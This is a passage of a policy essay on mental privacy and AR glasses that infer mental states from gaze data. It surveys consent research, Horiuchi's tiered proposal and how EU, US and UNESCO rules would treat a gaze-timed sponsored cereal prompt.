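One remedy is to ask wearers to consent to each inference separately. Bozkir and colleagues suggest that a wearer should be able to log in by gaze without letting the device infer their sexual preference or target adverts at them. They also want companies to explain how likely an inference is, and to leave every inference off until the wearer turns it on. But eleven inferences with three possible uses each would require 33 decisions, and most people would probably stop reading long before the last one. Bozkir and colleagues consider it unrealistic to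 rely on users alone to protect their privacy.

### What people said they would accept

Bozkir's survey asked people about inferences rather than sensors. After exclusions, it had 504 participants in the United States and 511 in Germany. Each participant rated 22 scenarios, covering 11 attributes on both augmented-reality glasses and a smartphone, from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable". The team randomly varied who would receive the data, how long they would keep it, and whether the scenario described a benefit. For example, an assistant that detected a heart condition might suggest seeing a doctor or inform the wearer's insurer and employer.

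For most attributes, respondents' comfort rarely reached the neutral point. They preferred uses that benefited them for all 11 inferred attributes. The survey found no significant difference between keeping data on the device and sending it to the app's cloud, except for sexual preference. Keeping data for a month instead of a day made no detectable difference either, but indefinite storage increased concern about five attributes, including stress and depression.

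Germans were more concerned than Americans about eight of the 11 attributes, although for two the difference disappeared when country was the only variable in the analysis. The comparison is also rough because the samples differed. The American sample was broadly representative by age, sex and ethnicity and had an average age of 44, while the German sample was balanced only by sex and had an average age of 30. The team adjusted for age, but that can't correct for every difference in recruitment.

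The survey found no difference in concern between glasses and smartphones. Most participants had never owned augmented-reality glasses, so they may have been guessing how wearing them would feel. The rating questions also referred to "data collected by" the device, not to gaze specifically. When the team asked participants what else would make them uncomfortable about the glasses, about 2% in each country mentioned gaze, while 11% of Americans and 13% of Germans mentioned health information.

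Describing a benefit can make people more likely to consent, which is a reason to distrust consent prompts. A company would probably get more people to agree to fatigue detection by presenting it as a safety feature than by mentioning advertising, even if it planned to use the same estimate for both.

### Brain data, bodily data or the inference

If consent alone isn't enough, the law needs to define what it protects. Mental privacy is a person's interest in controlling what others can learn about their thoughts, feelings and intentions. Lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether to protect it by regulating brain data, a wider set of bodily data, or the inferences drawn from data.

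In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to give special protection to brain activity and information from it. A rule about brain data has a clear boundary, and it focuses on devices that may sit inside the body or be hard to refuse. But it is easy to avoid by using other kinds of data. In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) imagines an employer who receives a score that rates a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The score might come from a headband that measures brain signals or from the applicant's old posts online. If both scores are equally accurate and the employer uses them in the same way, the applicant has the same problem, but a brain-data law may apply only to the headband.

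In *Neuron* in 2024, Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany proposed protecting "cognitive biometrics", which include neural data and other bodily data that can reveal mental states. Gaze, pupil size and heart rate would all qualify. This approach can protect data before anyone has inferred anything from it, which matters if a company might reanalyse old recordings with better software. It would also let a regulator check for a sensor, which is easier than finding out what a model has inferred.

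An assistant can often guess a wearer's goal without bodily signals such as eye movements. In Meta's goal-inference test, models used video, speech, app data and earlier activities but no eye tracking. A rule limited to bodily signals would not cover the wearer's calendar, and probably not the words they spoke.

Regulating the inference would close that gap, but a law about "mental data" could make a poor guess look like a fact about someone's mind. Horiuchi points to a study in which language models estimated people's personalities from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own reports, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation between people, but an employer might still act on the estimates. Horiuchi therefore proposes regulating claims about mental states without treating the claims as true.

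### Horiuchi's seven questions

The proposal, published in August 2026, would apply when technology produces a score, label, alert or similar output, someone treats that output as evidence about a person's mental state, and the output can be linked to that person. It would cover using a heart-rate reading to label someone anxious, but not the reading itself or ordinary personalisation based only on what people choose or do.

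Duties would begin when a company sets up a system to draw out such information. More would apply when the system produces an inference, and more again when someone uses that inference. Getting consent later would not excuse earlier secret collection. Companies would also have to record how they obtained an inference, including the task, the calibration and whether the person cooperated. The record could show, for instance, that an employer was judging office workers with an effort estimator calibrated on a card game.

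The answers to seven questions then determine how strict the rules are. The last column applies the questions to an assistant that recommends a sponsor's cereal when the shopper looks at the box, an example that Horiuchi doesn't discuss.

| Question | Effect of a yes | Sponsored cereal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the proposal apply? | Continue to the other questions | Yes, if the software treats a glance as interest |
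| 2. Does the system act on its inference without valid consent, in a way that could override or redirect an important choice? | Presumptive ban | Probably not, for cereal |
| 3. Is any stage hidden from the person? | Can contribute to a ban | Yes, if the shopper doesn't know about the timing |
| 4. Does the inference affect a major decision, such as hiring or insurance? | Tier 3, and can contribute to a ban | No |
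| 5. Would refusing cost the person something important, with no equivalent alternative? | Tier 3, and can contribute to a ban | Probably not |
| 6. Is there continuous monitoring, an invasive sensor or a vulnerable user? | At least tier 2 | Yes, if the glasses monitor gaze continuously |
| 7. Could a mistaken action cause serious harm that is hard to reverse? | At least tier 3 | No |

Tier 1 is for uses such as a mood diary that stays on the wearer's phone. It requires a plain explanation of what the software infers, a way to delete the data, and a default of not sharing it. Tier 2 adds explicit, renewable permission, separate controls for sensing and inference, an easy way to pause, and accuracy tests across different groups. Tier 3 adds independent review and validation for the actual use. If an institution makes the decision, it must also let a human overrule the software and, where feasible,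 offer an alternative that involves no mental inference.

The cereal prompt would therefore probably fall into tier 2. A hidden practice is presumptively banned only if it also involves a "core attribute", such as mental health or political commitment, and either affects a major decision or exploits an inferred weakness to impair someone's judgement. An assistant that secretly detected a gambler's relapse and timed betting adverts to exploit it would meet these conditions. The cereal case is less clear because Horiuchi lists intention as a core attribute but excludes ordinary preferences and momentary reactions, and a glance at a cereal box could be evidence of any of them.

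### Objections to the proposal

The most obvious objection is that the law could be too broad. Nearly every recommendation system predicts what people want, and covering them all would burden harmless services. Horiuchi replies that the exclusions keep ordinary personalisation out, but that the law would still cover a company that calls its estimate "engagement" if it uses the estimate as evidence of a mental state. That boundary is hard to apply to gaze, because software can time the same advert using either "looked at the box for two seconds", which describes conduct, or "is interested in the box", which describes a mental state. A regulator would need to provide examples for such cases before companies could know which rules applied to them.

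Conversely, some worry that a source-neutral rule would be too weak for brain implants. Horiuchi responds by adding duties for invasive or closely embodied devices, including rules on safety and removal. Others argue that existing privacy and consumer law is sufficient. Horiuchi accepts that the proposal should not duplicate existing duties, but points out that an inaccurate test can remain in use even under strict privacy controls.

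Horiuchi regards activity-based regulation as the most serious alternative. Lawmakers could ban covert manipulation or unfair hiring without defining mental inference, and Horiuchi accepts that this is better wherever they can define the harmful act and say who is responsible. Sponsored prompts seem to be such a case, since a law could forbid companies to time adverts by gaze. The wider proposal would add most where a company stores a label such as "anxious" and passes it on before anyone has used it.

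Horiuchi also concedes that the tiers and thresholds are provisional and that nobody has tested whether they would reduce harm. Companies would do much of the classifying themselves, which would give them a reason to answer the questions in their own favour.

### The cereal prompt under EU law

The EU's AI Act is already in force and bans some forms of manipulation. Under Article 5(1)(a), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), four conditions have to be met:

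1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The definition doesn't depend on the type of data, so it covers gaze. The shopper hears the cereal prompt but doesn't know why it came at that moment, which might satisfy the first condition. The Act's introduction mentions virtual reality as a setting that could make such techniques easier, but also says ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The fourth condition almost certainly rules out a ban, because buying the wrong cereal isn't significant harm. Prompts that led someone back to gambling would be a much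 stronger case for a ban, and the introduction recognises that harm can accumulate over time.

A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Tiredness is not on the list, so waiting until a shopper is tired would not by itself breach this ban.

The Act also bans inferring people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban could protect a shop worker whose employer used glasses to detect frustration, but not the shop's customers. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban applies from recruitment to dismissal, including in virtual workplaces. It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring mental effort, which may not count as an emotion.

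Gaze appears to meet the Act's definition of biometric data, which covers personal data produced by technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The data doesn't have to identify anyone. The Commission's guidelines on the bans allow a school to track students' gaze in an online exam to catch cheating, because this infers no emotion, but they treat emotion recognition that measures students' interest or attention as banned.

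The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. An assistant that uses gaze to infer what a wearer wants could therefore count as one even if it ignores feelings. Taken literally, the definition might even cover a headset that uses gaze to work out which button someone means to press, though lawmakers probably didn't intend that. The definition would not cover an assistant that inferred the same goal from a calendar, or one that detected only fatigue, because the Act's introduction classes fatigue as a physical state.

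This definition matters because emotion recognition that isn't banned is classed as high-risk, even in products for private use, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, meet standards for data and human oversight, and build in automatic logging. The workplace ban mentions only emotions, so it is less clear that it covers intentions.

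The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which took effect in July 2026, left the bans on manipulation and workplace emotion inference unchanged. It added bans, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, so a gaze-reading assistant released before then would not yet have to meet them. Separate transparency duties have applied since August 2026. One requires whoever deploys an emotion recognition system to tell people when it is operating on them, but it is unclear whether this duty would cover the company behind a wearer's own glasses.

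Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gaze data linked to a wearer's account is personal data, and so is a guess about the wearer based on it. A company using this data needs a legal basis, must explain its purposes, and must stop using the data for direct marketing if the wearer objects. If the company relies on consent, that consent must be freely given and specific, so permission to use gaze for selecting buttons would not cover using it for adverts.

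The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection only when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely, so gaze data used only to trigger an advert doesn't qualify. Gaze data that reveals a health condition or sexual orientation, even indirectly, can get extra protection. As Horiuchi notes, the GDPR has no general category for mental states. Its rule on automated decisions covers only those with legal or similarly significant effects, which a cereal recommendation is unlikely to have.

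EU consumer law may suit the cereal prompt best. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive uses almost the same test as the AI Act for impairing an informed decision, but it does not require significant harm. A practice only has to be likely to distort what the average consumer buys. Hiding the sponsor's payment would probably breach the directive. If the assistant disclosed the payment but not the timing, the outcome would be less certain.

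### American definitions and gaze

American protection depends much more on the state and on how it defines the data:

| State law | What it protects | Does it cover gaze? |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 amendment on neural data | Measurements of nervous-system activity, excluding anything inferred from non-neural data | Probably not |
| Colorado, 2024 amendment on biological data | Neural measurements, within a category limited to data used for identification | Probably not |
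| Montana, 2025 amendment on neural data | Data from neurotechnology, excluding physical effects such as pupil dilation | Probably not |
| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act | Listed identifiers, including iris scans and face geometry | An iris scan, but not gaze direction |
| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Health data, including health inferences from other data | If it reveals something about health |

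An eye camera records the effects of nerve activity without measuring the activity itself. Meta's wristband comes closer to measuring it because the band detects electrical signals from muscles. Data from the band may therefore have a stronger claim to legal protection than eye-tracking data, even though gaze can reveal more about what interests the wearer.

California's general privacy law is more useful for the cereal case. It treats both gaze data linked to a person and inferences about their preferences and psychological tendencies as personal information. Residents can ask what data a company holds about them and stop it from selling that data or sharing it for targeted advertising across different companies' services. But a company that uses gaze data only to time adverts inside its own assistant might not be selling or sharing that data.

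The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, whatever data they use. A hidden sponsor could make the prompt deceptive. To challenge the timing alone, the FTC would probably have to show that it was unfair, which requires substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid.

The MIND Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, covers gaze more explicitly. It would have the FTC study how to protect neural data and related data that can reveal mental states, and it names eye-tracking patterns as an example. But it mainly calls for a study and recommendations, so it would not itself prohibit the cereal prompt.

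Senators have also questioned Meta directly. In a March 2026 letter about facial recognition, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they asked how the company would obtain consent from wearers and bystanders, how long it would keep biometric data, and whether people could have it deleted. In October, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked what safeguards prevent the glasses from capturing intimate images without consent, and which images Meta uses to train AI. They gave the company until 25 November to answer, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026). These questions could reveal useful facts, but they focus on what the cameras capture and who can see it, so a company could answer them all satisfactorily and still use gaze data to time adverts.

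### UNESCO's guidance and a ban on influence loops

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, goes further than the American neural-data laws. According to Horiuchi, it recommends that countries consider treating any data, neural or not, as sensitive if it allows inferences about mental states, which would include gaze data. It also addresses targeted advertising without free and informed prior consent, and companies that require such data in exchange for a service. A country that followed this advice could require separate permission for the cereal prompt, but the recommendation isn't binding and gives wearers no remedy of their own.

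Rosenberg proposes banning influence loops that adjust to a person's reactions in real time. He also wants platforms to stop storing the behavioural data they need for augmented reality, to tell people whenever they monitor emotional reactions, and to make virtual salespeople identify their sponsors.

His ban might not cover the simplest version of the cereal prompt, in which the assistant speaks once when the shopper looks at the box. The assistant has used gaze to choose the moment but hasn't adjusted to the shopper's reaction. It would enter a loop if it then detected that the shopper was losing interest and switched its pitch from fibre to price. To stop both, lawmakers would also have to restrict using gaze to trigger adverts.

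The ban could also be too broad. It could cover a chatbot that suggests a cheaper cereal when a shopper says "that's too expensive", or an assistant that adapts its arguments to a wearer who has asked to be talked out of smoking. Limiting the ban to assistants that pursue a sponsor's goal by adapting to bodily reactions would protect both uses. But it would also let a sponsored chatbot adapt to what people say, and the evidence that this persuades them is much stronger than the evidence for adapting to their pulse.

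### Proving a breach

Rules about the effect of a prompt are hard to enforce because the effect may be small. Suppose shoppers accept 50% of prompts shown at random times and 52.3% of prompts timed using their gaze. An investigator with a large company's data could detect that difference, but a single wearer would need many years of prompts to do so.

Even a perfect experiment wouldn't identify which shoppers bought something because of the prompt's timing. Of every 523 accepted prompts, 500 would have been accepted anyway, so the timing would explain only about 4% of the purchases. That is too small a share for any one shopper to show from these figures that the timing probably caused their own purchase. A regulator could still use the figures to show an effect on shoppers as a group, which would help more under laws that concern average consumers than in lawsuits over individual losses.

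Rules about how a company uses data are easier to enforce. An investigator could read the software, or replay the same shopping trip with different gaze recordings and see whether the adverts changed. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they comply, and lets wearers request the data held about them.

| Rule | What an investigator would have to show | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
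| AI Act ban on manipulation | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision and actual or likely significant harm | Randomised tests and evidence of harm |
| AI Act ban on emotion inference | Use of biometric data to infer emotions at work or in education | Technical documents and settings |
| GDPR | Use of gaze without a legal basis or for an undisclosed purpose | The company's records and consent screens |
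| EU consumer law | A practice likely to distort an average shopper's purchases | Sales tests and missing disclosures |
| Illinois biometric law | Collection of a listed identifier without written permission | Device data and consent forms |
| Horiuchi's proposal | A missing safeguard, or a practice in the banned category | The required records of each inference |
| Rosenberg's ban | Reactions that alter the next attempt to persuade | Software logs and replay tests |

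Under the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority, and companies that violate the Act's bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are severe. In Illinois, people can sue for $1,000 or more without proving that they lost money, which makes a narrow definition much easier to enforce than many broader ones.

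Evidence of what triggered an advert may be hardest to obtain when all the processing happens on the glasses, because the assistant could delete the gaze reading right after delivering the advert. A law could require the device to log what triggered each sponsored prompt and let the wearer inspect the log. Each entry would need to contain only "gaze on product", so the device wouldn't have to keep the recording of the wearer's eyes.
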